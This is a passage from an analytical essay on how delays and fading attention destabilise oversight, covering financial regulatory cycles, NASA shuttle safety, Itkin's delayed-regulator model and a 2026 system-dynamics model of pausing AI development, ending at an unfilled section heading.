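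In the oldest case, Parliament responded to the crash of 1720 with the Bubble Act, which banned new joint-stock companies unless Parliament approved them. Parliament repealed the act in 1825, under heavy lobbying and at the height of the next bubble. That bubble burst the same year and led to another round of reform.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he describes its stages as a reform law, half-hearted implementation, weak enforcement and finally repeal of some of the law. At the time, agencies were still writing many of the rules for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis.

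Right after a financial crisis, public anger is strong enough to defeat the banks, but the anger fades while the banks keep lobbying. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, explains the banks' advantage using the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially likely to be weakened because they make credit harder to get, and even groups that represent investors may oppose them.

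By mid-2018, Congress had raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Regulators had relaxed the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, and had never adopted the draft limits on bankers' bonuses.

Politicians may loosen rules even without pressure from lobbyists. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a formal model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to set themselves apart from incompetent ones. Karsten Müller compared many countries and found that rules meant to restrain credit follow an electoral cycle, which independent central banks do little to prevent. Elections come every few years, so they cannot explain why one law lasted a century and another only a few years, but they may affect when loosening begins.

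Relaxing a rule sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. A 2002 law on company accounts led to audits that cost small firms too much, and regulators eased the requirement in 2006. Coffee thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high. We can't say that strictness overshot without knowing the right level, and Dagher takes no position on what that is.

### Feedback or chance?

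The two explanations predict different timing. If disasters strike with the same probability every year, the gaps between them vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to the average gap. If hidden risk instead starts near zero after each disaster and rises steadily, disasters rarely come close together, and the standard deviation is only 52 per cent of the average gap, compared with zero for a perfectly regular cycle.

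The similar gaps between the Apollo fire, the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia, 19 and 17 years, are only weak evidence of a cycle. If accidents happened purely by chance, two gaps would be at least that similar about 6 per cent of the time. If risk rose steadily after each accident, as it would with feedback, they would be that similar about 11 per cent of the time, which is only about twice as often. The regularity also disappears if we count flights instead of years. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight and Columbia on the 113th, and if every flight had carried the same risk, the accidents would have been at least that unevenly spaced 44 per cent of the time.

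Financial reforms have lasted for very different lengths of time, as Coffee's own examples show.

| Reform | Crisis behind it | Time before a major retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble Act | Crash of 1720 | About a century |
| American securities laws and the Glass-Steagall Act | Crash of 1929 | About 50 years |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Crisis of 2008 | A few years at most |

A true sine curve has a fixed period, as do the steady swings of the shower equation, but reforms last for different lengths of time. Coffee attributes this partly to the crash of 1929 having produced vivid villains, whereas few voters understood what had gone wrong in 2008. That is plausible, but an explanation fitted to each case afterwards does little to help predict how long the next reform will last.

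Irregular timing does not rule out feedback, however. Suppose that full attention prevents every disaster, that attention fades by about 63 per cent every five years, and that without it a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The gaps between disasters then average about 55 years, with a standard deviation of about 50. Even with feedback, the timing is almost as irregular as pure chance, because attention fades long before the next disaster. It would take several hundred disasters to distinguish this feedback from chance by timing alone.

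A better test is whether oversight weakened before a disaster and made it more likely. There is good evidence that this happened with the shuttle. Leveson and colleagues point out that NASA knew about the problems behind both accidents and handled them badly. But investigators examined the safety program only because a shuttle had been lost, and an equally run-down program might have gone unnoticed for years with better luck.

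Dagher's study has a similar weakness, because all ten booms ended in a crash. A fair test would include booms in which governments loosened the rules and no crash followed. Dagher notes that statistical tests of this kind are difficult because regulation is hard to quantify. Looser rules may have contributed to a more recent failure, that of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed, which put it above the 2010 threshold for the strictest supervision but below the 2018 threshold. It is uncertain whether the older rules would have saved it.

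We can learn more about why strictness falls by comparing places that suffered the same shock. Europe also went through the 2008 crisis, but Coffee found no comparable retreat there by 2018. Coffee attributes this to the fact that no single election can change the European Union's direction, which slows both reform and the reaction against it. In terms of the shower equation, Europe has a lower gain. Ten years of evidence is enough to show that rules do not weaken at the same rate everywhere after a crisis, but not to tell whether Europe has a slow cycle or none.

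Strictness also varied within the United States. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares bank and asset manager regulation from 2008 to 2018 and attributes the differences to regulators' ideas about the purpose of regulation and their concern for their reputations. Public memory of the crisis was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the differences.

The evidence best fits a mixture of feedback and chance. Success and lobbying make oversight less strict, which makes a disaster more likely, but chance largely determines when it happens. A model of such a regulator should let disasters occur at random, with a probability that depends on strictness, rather than assume a regular cycle.

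### Rules that accumulate while oversight weakens

Some critics of financial regulation reject the idea of a cycle because they think rules almost never go away. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argues for an "Iron Law of Financial Regulation", in which legislators write laws in the middle of a crisis, when they know least about what went wrong, and then find them very hard to change. Her *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* uses the same political origins to explain why the 2010 act was so costly to put into practice. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Too Safe to Succeed* (2025), from a group that campaigns against the act, describes it as too entrenched for real reform because it now serves so many special interests. Coffee expects organised interests to weaken rules, while the campaigners expect them to defend the rules. Both can happen, since a large bank that has already paid to comply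 may welcome a rule that keeps out smaller rivals.

The size of the rulebooks supports the critics of the sine curve, which implies that strictness returns to where it started. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, published by ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, reports that Britain's rulebook for the soundness of banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017. Dodd-Frank ran to 364,844 words and required 243 rule-making processes at eleven agencies. Coffee, writing after six years of retreat, still considered the remaining American rules clearly better than those before the crisis.

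Word counts are a poor measure of strictness, though. Changing a single number can raise a threshold fivefold without making the law shorter, and a rule has little effect if nobody enforces it. If a rulebook grows by 80 per cent while enforcement of each rule falls by half, overall strictness drops by 10 per cent. Longer rulebooks also don't prove that banks are safer. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reported that SRISK, a measure of risk to the whole financial system, was higher than in 2008. It also cited work by Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the reforms had made no material difference to key measures of banks' risk-taking.

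The accident board found that NASA's shuttle managers deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the fundamentals of safety, even as the safety program behind those regulations was deteriorating. Rules stay in force until somebody repeals them, but inspectors, budgets and attention need constant renewal. A model therefore needs separate stocks for rules and enforcement effort, because rules can keep accumulating while enforcement effort rises and falls.

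## A simulated regulator that acts on old information

Oversight at NASA and in banking tightened after disasters, but the regulator in Itkin's model of enforcement responds to how common risky behavior is. It punishes more often when there is more of it, using measurements that are out of date. Itkin asked whether this lag alone can destabilize a population, without outside shocks, malicious actors or coordination. Itkin's examples of such regulators range from financial supervisors to the moderators of online platforms.

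### The equation

Each actor behaves either compliantly or riskily (Itkin's word is "radical"). If x is the share of actors who behave riskily, then

x'(t) = x(t) [1 − x(t)] [a − C p(x(t−Δ))]

Itkin writes the delay as Δ instead of τ. The other terms are:

- a is what an actor gains from risky behavior compared with compliant behavior, before any punishment.
- C is what a punishment costs the actor.
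- p is the probability of punishment, not a growth rate as in the pond equation. It depends on x(t−Δ), the share of risky actors one delay ago.
- x(1 − x) reflects imitation, because behavior can spread only if there are actors of both kinds.

*Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (Alboszta and Miękisz, 2004) derives the last factor by assuming that randomly chosen players copy randomly chosen opponents. The chance that players of different kinds meet is then proportional to x(1 − x), and the difference in their payoffs determines how readily one copies the other. In Itkin's model, the final bracket is that difference, so risky behavior spreads while the bracket is positive and declines while it is negative.

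The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / [1 + e^(−k(x − x_c))]

At the threshold x_c the regulator punishes half the time, so x_c works as a soft version of a tolerated level. The parameter k is the sharpness of the response, which affects the gain of the loop but is not the gain itself. If k is 10, the probability of punishment rises from 12 per cent when the risky share is 20 percentage points below the threshold to 88 per cent when it is 20 points above. If k is 20, the same rise occurs within 10 points on either side.

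### The critical delay

The derivation turns this equation into the shower equation:

1. At the balance point x*, the final bracket is zero, so p(x*) = a/C. For the S-shaped curve this gives x* = x_c + (1/k) ln[a/(C − a)].
2. Let u be a small departure from x*. Because the bracket is zero at the balance point, a small change in today's share has no effect of its own, and only the old share matters: u'(t) = −b u(t−Δ), with b = C x*(1 − x*) p'(x*).
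3. The slope of the curve at the balance point is p'(x*) = k(a/C)(1 − a/C), so b = k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C).
4. This is the shower equation with b as the gain, so the balance point stops being stable when bΔ reaches π/2. The critical delay is therefore

Δ_c = π / [2 k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)]

Suppose a is 1, C is 2, k is 10 and the threshold is 0.5. Punishing half the time cancels the benefit of risky behavior, so half the actors are risky at the balance point. The gain is 10 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the critical delay is about 1.26 time units. Halving the sharpness k to 5 doubles the critical delay to about 2.51.

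A risky practice that is still rare and almost never punished spreads at rate a, which in this example means that it doubles every 0.69 time units. The critical delay is therefore about 1.8 doubling times. If the practice would double every year without punishment, the balance holds only if the regulator acts on figures less than about 22 months old. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires figures no more than about five months old.

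As in the shower, a gentle enough response settles at any delay, provided that a balance point still exists.

### Why the swings stay bounded

Past the critical delay, the swings cannot keep widening forever as they do in the shower equation, because a share must stay between 0 and 1. The length of the delay also limits them. Once the risky share rises past the balance point, it can keep rising for at most one delay before the regulator sees this. In that time, the odds of risky to compliant actors multiply by at most e^(aΔ), the same factor that limited control in the pond. In the example, a delay of 2.5 units allows odds of at most 12 to 1, or a risky share of 92 per cent.

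Itkin also proves that the swings settle at a size that increases smoothly from zero as the delay passes Δ_c. Two features of the model weaken the feedback loop as swings widen: imitation slows when one kind of actor becomes rare, and the probability of punishment flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. To show that these effects are always strong enough to limit the swings, Itkin expands the equation to third order around the balance point and calculates a coefficient whose sign determines whether wider swings grow or shrink. The coefficient is (a/C − 1) times a positive number. Since a/C is below 1 whenever a balance point exists, the coefficient is negative and wider swings shrink.

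If the coefficient had been positive, a regulator whose delay was slowly lengthening could have gone from calm to large swings without warning. In *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017) find that the swings also start small in a related model, with a size proportional to the square root of the excess delay. They still grow quickly at first, since a delay 1 per cent too long produces swings half as large as a delay 4 per cent too long.

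### Agents that react and agents that learn

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities, with many links within each community and few between them. At every step, each agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behavior. More radical choices bring larger rewards, especially if the agent's neighbors are making them too. The regulator sets an alarm level by averaging all agents' activity, and an agent's chance of punishment depends on the alarm level Δ steps earlier. Itkin ran each setting 50 times, with 500 steps per run.

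The main experiment compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities, including an 8 per cent chance of radical behavior. Reactive agents respond immediately to the latest alarm they can see and have no memory. Learning agents keep a running estimate of how well each choice has worked in each of 36 situations, and usually pick the one with the highest estimate.

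Itkin calls a run a "runaway" if radical agents ever exceed 40 per cent of the population in the second half of the run. The word is misleading, because the radicals' average share over that half never exceeded 30 per cent in any such run. The table shows how often these runs with large swings occurred.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
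| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The result for fixed agents is built into the model, because they ignore the alarm and so there is no feedback loop for a delay to destabilise. Reactive agents were stable in every run without a delay and in 90 per cent of runs with a two-step delay, but with a three-step delay 62 per cent of runs had large swings.

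Reactive agents see the same delayed alarm level as the regulator. It is a poor measure of how others are behaving now, but it accurately indicates the current risk of punishment because the regulator acts on it too. An agent who turns radical when the alarm is low is therefore making a sensible choice, and the swings occur because nearly all agents make that choice at the same time.

Itkin concludes that learning protects against delay, since learning agents remember past punishments and do not exploit every quiet period. The protection is partial, because their rate of large swings was still climbing at the longest delays, and reached 72 per cent at 30 steps in a separate series with a sharper regulator. Learning also reduced stability when there was no delay, with only about 42 per cent of runs stable, compared with all runs with reactive agents. The comparison does not establish that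 memory is responsible for the protection. Learning agents have different histories and sometimes act at random, so they may simply be less likely to act at the same time.

The order of the three groups stayed the same under several changes. On a denser network, reactive agents produced large swings in every run once the delay reached eight steps, and learning agents did so in 77 per cent of runs at 20 steps. But the exact rates depend on how a large swing is defined. Raising the cut-off from 40 to 50 per cent radical agents lowers the rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps from 96 to 64 per cent.

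Itkin calls the equation a caricature, not a forecast, and the simulation uses no records from real regulators. The simulated agents cannot communicate or plan together, as firms in an industry can, and the regulator watches only one alarm. A simulation step does not correspond to a fixed amount of time in the equation, so the 1.26 units of the worked example cannot be compared with the three steps at which reactive agents became unstable. Finally, x is a share of actors, so it can represent how many firms take a risk but not how large the risk becomes, which a model of growing AI capability has to include.

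### A regulator that adapts

Itkin also let the regulator learn. At each step it could choose one of six levels of force, from none to two and a half times the usual level. Its score fell as the number of radical agents rose and, less steeply, as it used more force. It saw the same delayed alarm as before. The agents learned too, and the delay was six steps.

| Regulator | Stable | Smaller swings | Large swings |
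|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Learning | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Itkin suggests that a regulator acting on old information may be able to make large swings smaller but not restore stability. The evidence for even this is weak. With 50 runs of each kind, the 12-point drop in large swings is compatible with anything from a 5-point increase to a 29-point decrease.

A regulator can also learn the wrong thing. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), a companion paper, adds a classifier that sometimes mistakes useful activity for dangerous activity. The regulator adjusts how much extra scrutiny it gives to suspicious agents who link separate communities. It settled on about 50 per cent extra scrutiny however often the classifier raised false alarms, and training it four times as long made no difference. Its score counted false alarms, which depended only on the classifier,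 but left out the harm done by acting on them, so more scrutiny always improved the score. A real agency would have the same problem if it were judged by the violations it missed but not by the harmless work it stopped.

The companion paper also tested whether classifier errors make delay more dangerous, and found that they do not. Large swings occurred in 6 per cent of runs at delays of up to four steps and in 30 per cent at eight steps, whatever the error rate. The design largely guarantees this result, because errors affected which agents the regulator singled out, but the alarm still reflected every agent's actual behavior. A real regulator's figures on the whole industry would contain errors too, and the experiment does not cover that case.

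### Sharp or gradual

Itkin advises institutions to respond gradually rather than at sharp thresholds. The simulations support this advice with respect to stability. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, large swings occurred in 16 per cent of runs when k was 3, 28 per cent when it was 7, 52 per cent when it was 10 and 64 per cent when it was 40. A regulator whose response is already very sharp would gain little stability by making it slightly more gradual.

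But stability is only one thing a regulator wants. A sharp response also keeps the risky share close to the threshold when circumstances change. Suppose that in the worked example a new technology raises the benefit of risky behavior from 1 to 1.6. Itkin's formulas give the following:

| Sharpness k | Critical delay before the change | Risky share before | Risky share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 50% | 57% |
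| 10 | 1.26 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 2.51 | 50% | 78% |
| 2.5 | 5.03 | 50% | 100% |

The last row no longer has a balance point. The most gradual regulator punishes only 78 per cent of the time even when every actor is risky, and the new benefit is worth taking unless punishment is at least 80 per cent likely. This regulator therefore loses control completely, although it is never unstable.

Sharpness is also different from severity. Doubling the penalty C from 2 to 4 lowers the risky share in the original example from 50 to 39 per cent but shortens the critical delay from 1.26 to 0.88. If the sharpness is also halved, the risky share falls to 28 per cent and the critical delay lengthens to 2.08. So a regulator who wants stability does not have to accept more risky behavior. However, the regulator would then punish some actors when risky behavior is still rare, which a sharp threshold would avoid.

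Whether the swings add to total harm depends on how harm grows with the number of risky acts. Over a full cycle, the average probability of punishment is a/C, the same as at the balance point. In the symmetrical worked example, the average risky share also stays at one half. If harm is proportional to the number of risky acts, the swings therefore do no more damage than a steady state. If harm rises with the square of that number, as it might when accidents overwhelm the emergency services, a population whose risky share is 10 per cent half the time and 90 per cent the other half suffers 64 per cent more harm than one that stays at 50 per cent.

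When a single instance of an act could be a disaster, a gradual response is a poor choice because it tolerates the first cases. A sharp response triggered by how common the act has become is hardly better, since it also waits for cases to accumulate. In the equation, risky behavior declines towards zero at any delay if the expected penalty exceeds the benefit (C p > a) no matter how rare the act is. The regulator then no longer adjusts punishment to old figures, just as a government that kept R below 1 could leave its lockdown in place.

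Punishing an act strictly, regardless of how common it is, requires penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit. This may be impossible if a firm can make more from the act than it could ever pay in fines. It also depends on catching individual acts reliably. Itkin found that when the classifier mislabelled many more useful and harmless agents as dangerous, a measure of the harm and cost of enforcement rose from 0.039 to 0.088, but the average payoff to agents hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that average would have missed the problem. Strict punishment therefore suits acts that are easy to recognise and have few harmless versions.

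Delay can also make enforcement ineffective without causing swings. The companion paper cites a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which removing illegal content from a platform had a negligible effect once removal took longer than about two weeks, presumably because most people who were going to see the content had already seen it.

### Delays that do not destabilise

Whether delay causes instability depends on what is delayed. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by Ryota Iijima that found a class of discrete-time models whose mixed equilibrium stays stable at any delay. Alboszta and Miękisz show how this can happen by comparing two kinds of delay in the same game. In the first, players copy each other based on past payoffs, and long delays cause oscillation. In the second, new players join some time after their parents played, and the equilibrium stays stable however long the delay.

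In the first kind of delay, old payoffs act on today's population, which may already have changed, so the correction can be too large or in the wrong direction. In the second, old payoffs act on the population that earned them. For example, in a game where each strategy does well only against the other, if 80 per cent of the parents play one strategy, each earns a quarter as much as a parent playing the other, so the two groups have equal numbers of children. Every new cohort is split equally between the strategies, whatever the mix among its parents, and moves the population towards the balance point without overshooting it.

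Itkin's regulator is of the first kind because it punishes whoever is acting now. A rule that affected only new firms might behave more like the second kind, but only if conditions at the same earlier time determined both how many firms of each type entered and how well each type did.

Making part of the response faster is a more practical remedy. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues study a population where some payoffs arrive late and the rest arrive immediately. If at most half are late, the balance point is stable however long the delay. Near the balance point, their equation has the same form as Itkin's, so the result also applies to a regulator who can make half of the correction immediately, for instance through inspectors who can act on the spot. A smaller immediate share also helps. If a quarter of the correction in the worked example is immediate, the critical delay for the rest rises from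 1.26 to 2.16 time units.

Variation in the delay also helps. For delays spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Ben-Khalifa and colleagues' formula gives a critical average delay of 1.97 units in the same example. However, *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (2011), an earlier paper by Iijima, shows that reducing delay does not always improve stability. In some games that move in discrete steps, a small probability of receiving late information stabilises the balance point, but a large probability destabilises it. When all players react to the same fresh information at once, they can all overreact, and a few players with old information may reduce the overall swing.

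## A 2026 system-dynamics model of pausing AI

AI capability keeps growing, unlike the risks in Itkin's model, and each advance can speed up the next. A model of AI regulation therefore needs a reinforcing loop for capability as well as a balancing loop for the response. Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe a model with both loops in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted in June 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

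The model came out of AI Safety Camp, an online program that ran from January to April 2026. Petillo's project there aimed to map the pathways to an international treaty pausing AI development, and to offer strategic insights to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, and to its allies. The project plan did not assume that a treaty was the best policy, but Petillo does have a position in the debate. Haimes (2025) introduces Petillo as PauseAI's onboarding team lead in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*. Petillo's earlier post *Lenses of Control* presents a theory that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not to build it. The post defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

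### Layers, loops and a scale from 0 to 1

The team built the model in Insight Maker, a web-based simulation tool, and arranged it in three layers. The bottom layer, reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. The middle layer, perception, covers the harms that people already suffer and those they may face later. The top layer is response, where activists, a worried public and the AI industry compete to shape national and international rules. The rules slow development in the bottom layer, which closes the balancing loop.

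Capability grows through a reinforcing loop, because each advance brings better research tools and more investment. More capable AI also helps safety researchers and gives them more advanced systems to study. But those systems are harder to control, so the outcome depends on control relative to capability. If researchers' ability to control AI doubled while capability tripled, the ratio of control to capability would fall by a third.

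Public grievance drives the balancing loop. As capability advances, companies do more harm to the rest of society and the risk of losing control of AI rises. Both make people angrier, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up this process, and vested interests obstruct it. Industry influence drives a reinforcing loop. Fast development makes the economy more dependent on AI. This pays for lobbying against a pause, which lets development continue. Petillo and colleagues think this loop grows stronger when politicians see AI mainly as a contest between countries, and that a visible disaster or scandal can interrupt it.

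Every variable runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions break down. This limits the model's use for studying late responses. For example, if capability is at 0.25, a response that takes two doublings of capability to arrive comes just as capability reaches 1.

The model's variables are also continuous, which suits some of them badly. Public anger about a technology often follows a few unpredictable, headline-making disasters, but the model uses a steady "incident rate". A disaster expected once every four years becomes a quarter of a disaster every year, and grievance rises smoothly. If disasters came at random at that rate, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of going eight years without one. The model leaves out this wait, which could be the longest delay in the loop.

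### From a new capability to a binding rule

Suppose a company releases an AI system that is much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer networks. Several steps have to happen before a binding rule slows the development of its successors. Petillo and colleagues describe most of the losses in the table below and say that every step also takes time. The delays listed are plausible for this example.

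| Step | How the signal weakens | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| The capability causes harm | Many attacks fail or stay small | Waiting for a serious attack |
| People learn that AI was involved | Employees who know the risks have weak legal protection if they speak out | Tracing the attack |
| Awareness becomes grievance | Some people see a one-off accident | Further incidents that show a pattern |
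| Grievance becomes political pressure | Some experts think regulation is hopeless and stay quiet | Organising a campaign |
| Pressure becomes a binding rule | Voluntary commitments make a law seem unnecessary, and companies redefine "safety" to mean minor problems | Drafting, negotiation and a vote |
| The rule slows development | Nobody can recall a model that anyone may download, and developers may spread training over many sites to avoid limits on computing power | Compliance and enforcement |

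Each step passes on only part of the signal it receives and adds its own delay. If five of these steps each pass on 70 per cent of the signal and take six months, about 17 per cent of the original concern arrives, two and a half years late. One unusually strong step could make up for the lost signal. If politicians responded six times as strongly as the pressure on them warranted, the response would be back to full strength but still two and a half years late.

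Petillo and colleagues consider it critical to skip steps or greatly reduce their loss or delay. They suggest that transparency bills such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act could therefore matter more than their mild provisions imply, if the bills help governments respond faster to incidents. But they consider it even more important to add gain. This could come from the public, who might react to an incident more strongly than the harm alone would justify, perhaps because they misunderstand it or because they correctly see it as a sign of worse to come. It could also come from politicians who take the lead and go further than voters demand.

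### The capacity and limiter model

The case for gain comes from a second, much smaller model, in which a capacity grows by itself and a limiter holds it back. The gap between them adds to the limiter. Petillo and colleagues report that the result depends on a single ratio: the rate at which the gap turns into new restriction divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if this ratio is below 1, grows linearly if it is exactly 1, and eventually levels off if it is above 1. They found that the other variables changed only the scale of the graph.

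The equations here are a reconstruction from that description, and the team's own may differ in detail. Let C be capability and L the restriction on it, and let the gap be G = C − L. Then

C' = pG
L' = qG

Capability grows at rate p when there is no restriction, and q is the gain of the political response. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

G' = (p − q)G

Each unit of gap adds p units of capability and q units of restriction a year, so the gap shrinks only if q is larger than p. The three outcomes follow:

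- If q is less than p, the gap grows exponentially at rate p − q, and capability grows with it.
- If q equals p, the gap stays constant, so capability rises by the same amount every year.
- If q is greater than p, the gap shrinks towards zero and capability levels off.

The ratio q/p also determines where capability levels off. With no initial restriction, capability ends at q/(q − p) times its starting level, so it doubles if q/p is 2 and grows elevenfold if q/p is 1.1. A response that only just meets the team's condition may therefore stop growth far too late to be useful.

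This small model assumes that one unit of restriction cancels exactly one unit of capability. Putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 does not justify that assumption, because half of full AGI and half of the strictest possible regulation are not amounts of the same thing. The actual ratio would be hard to measure.

### What a delay changes

In the reconstruction, restriction responds to today's gap, although the full model's path from harm to regulation has delays at every step. Suppose instead that lawmakers add restriction in proportion to the gap as it was one delay ago, so that L'(t) = qG(t−τ). Then

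G'(t) = pG(t) − qG(t−τ)

This is the first section's pond equation, with the gap in place of the surplus and q as the gain, so the same limits apply. The ratio q/p must still exceed 1, but it now also has an upper limit, which is about 2.5 when pτ is 0.5. Once pτ reaches 1, no ratio stabilizes the gap. Nishiguchi (2021) proves the exact condition in *Stability region and critical delay*.

Turning the condition round gives the longest delay that a particular ratio can tolerate. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, state it in a form that becomes, in the notation used here,

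τ = arccos(p/q) / √(q² − p²)

The next table applies this formula to a capability that doubles every year when unrestricted. If the capability doubled every six months, the delays would be half as long.

| Ratio q/p | Final capability (start = 1) | Longest delay that still settles (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 16.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4.8 |
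| 10 | 1.11 | 2.6 |

A stronger response stops capability at a lower level but requires more recent information. No ratio makes up for a delay longer than the pond's limit of 1.44 doubling times, which is about 17 months here. In the original version, only the ratio affected the shape of the graph, but with a delay, pτ affects it too.

Even when the gap closes, delay causes an overshoot at all but the lowest ratios. With a ratio of 2 and no delay, capability rises smoothly from 1 to 2. If the delay is about 8.7 months (pτ = 0.5) and lawmakers begin tracking the gap at the start, capability rises to about 2.6 after two years, then falls back and eventually settles at 2. It falls because growth in these equations is negative when restriction exceeds capability. Real capability would be more likely to stay at 2.6 or go higher, since people do not forget how to build a system when a law forbids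 it.

With the same delay and a ratio of 4, the loop no longer settles. The gap grows to 1.6 times its starting size, then reverses until restriction exceeds capability by 3.1 times the starting gap. It then swings back until capability exceeds restriction by 6.2 times the starting gap. The equations soon produce a negative capability, which is impossible, so they show that the balance fails but can't be used to estimate the size of real swings.

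Spreading the delay over several stages made the shower easier to control, and something similar holds here. Bernard and Crauste prove that if the loop settles with a fixed delay, it also settles when the same average delay is spread out in almost any way. A real government's response is spread out, so the limits in the table are somewhat cautious for it.

Making part of the response immediate also helps, as in Itkin's model. If the ratio is 2 and three-quarters of the response is immediate, their conditions show that the gap closes however late the remaining quarter arrives. Lawmakers could make some of the response nearly immediate by writing limits in advance that take effect automatically when an AI system passes a particular test.

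### When more gain helps

The advice to add gain is right while the ratio is below 1, because the gap then keeps growing whatever the delay. Suppose losses along the path reduce the ratio from 3 to 0.5. If public anger makes the response four times as strong, the ratio rises to 2, and the loop settles as long as the delay is less than about ten months. If anger makes it ten times as strong, the ratio rises to 5, and the delay has to be under five months. A government that takes eight months to respond would be better off with the smaller increase.

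If the delay is 18 months and capability doubles every year, no amount of gain closes the gap permanently. Halving the delay to nine months makes any ratio between 1 and about 2.4 workable. Nobody has measured either q or τ for AI policy, so adding gain is risky. In this equation, a shorter delay helps at every ratio, including those below 1, where it slows the growth of the gap. The team's case for transparency laws therefore holds up better than its case for gain when a delay is added, even though the team thinks gain matters more.

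A supporter of a pause could reasonably object that these limits assume lawmakers relax the rules whenever restriction exceeds capability. If lawmakers never relax the rules and capability cannot fall, a strong enough response closes the gap permanently, however long the delay. This makes high gain much more attractive. The situation resembles a lockdown that a government leaves in place once infections are falling.

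However, a pause cannot undo the growth that happens before it starts. It also has to last, but oversight of the space shuttle and of American banks weakened once memories of the disasters that prompted it had faded. High gain therefore suits a rule that is hard to repeal, such as a treaty with strong verification, better than one that each new government can rewrite.

### What the model is for

Petillo and colleagues hold that the value of system dynamics lies in working out what causes what, and they use the simulated curves mainly to check for consistency. They contrast this with the view that the curves are the product and the diagram exists to generate them.

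The team began by writing plain-English accounts of feedback loops in AI policy. Some members then searched the literature for evidence for and against these accounts, while others drew diagrams connecting the most important ones. When the simulation produced an implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it.

The team rejected versions of the model whose curves looked wrong to them. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in an argument, but it makes a plausible curve from the finished model weak evidence that the future will look like that. The team also included a causal account only if it concerned governance that limits capability, so the model is of little use for assessing policies that reduce harm without slowing AI down, such as better defenses against cyberattacks.

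The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters over reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold. They cite a lack of time and the limits of their software, and call the analysis the natural next step. They also say that results which depend on precise settings would be a sign of modelling error. That is often true, but their own small model is an exception. Even when it is built correctly, a ratio of 0.99 leads to endless growth and a ratio of 1.01 leads to a plateau. With a ratio of 2 and yearly doubling, the model settles if the delay is ten months but not if it is eleven. Near such boundaries, results may be correct even though they depend on precise settings. A sensitivity analysis should therefore report which side of each boundary the plausible values fall on. It would still not test the model's structure, as was the case for World3.

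### The dispute over false precision

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it puts exact numbers on poorly understood ideas, which makes them look settled. The objection has some force here because the model's public grievance variable has no unit. Two people who disagree about whether its true value is 0.6 or 0.3 have no agreed way to find out, whereas anyone can compare World3's population with a census.

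Petillo and colleagues reply that the critics misunderstand what such a model represents. They say it maps a small part of something much larger than anyone could specify, and does not claim to formalise what is generally known. They also say that being specific made them less certain, because assumptions that had seemed harmless became uncomfortable once they had to be exact enough to calculate with, and the team became aware of more things it did not know.

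They refer readers to *Lenses of Control* for a fuller version of the argument, in which Petillo contrasts two ways of thinking about a designed system. An engineer with a "wide-to-narrow" view understands the field, chooses a goal and tries to reduce the system's departures from it. The "narrow-to-wide" view starts from the fact that designers see only a small part of the world and cannot foresee most of what their work will change. Aircraft engineers have mostly succeeded at preventing crashes, a wide-to-narrow problem, but have put much less effort into how jets affect society. Petillo argues that predicting the effects of a new technology would require a model of the whole world, including the person running the model, so every usable model leaves something out and loses accuracy.

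The reply is convincing about the people who build a model, because anyone who has to choose a number for how quickly grievance turns into law will notice how little evidence there is for it. People who only use the finished model do not have to make such choices. The team designed its adjustable settings for activist organisations and policymakers, who can move a slider and watch a smooth curve respond without seeing the uncertainty behind it. The documentation explains individual parameters and the reasons for them, but a screenshot of a curve can easily circulate without it.

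The missing sensitivity analysis would produce a range of curves for each setting, which would answer much of the objection. Until then, the diagram is more useful than the curves, because a reader who disagrees with it can point to the link that seems wrong. Petillo and colleagues recommend using the diagram this way and invite others to correct it.

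## Delays in the AI policy record, 2023 to 2026

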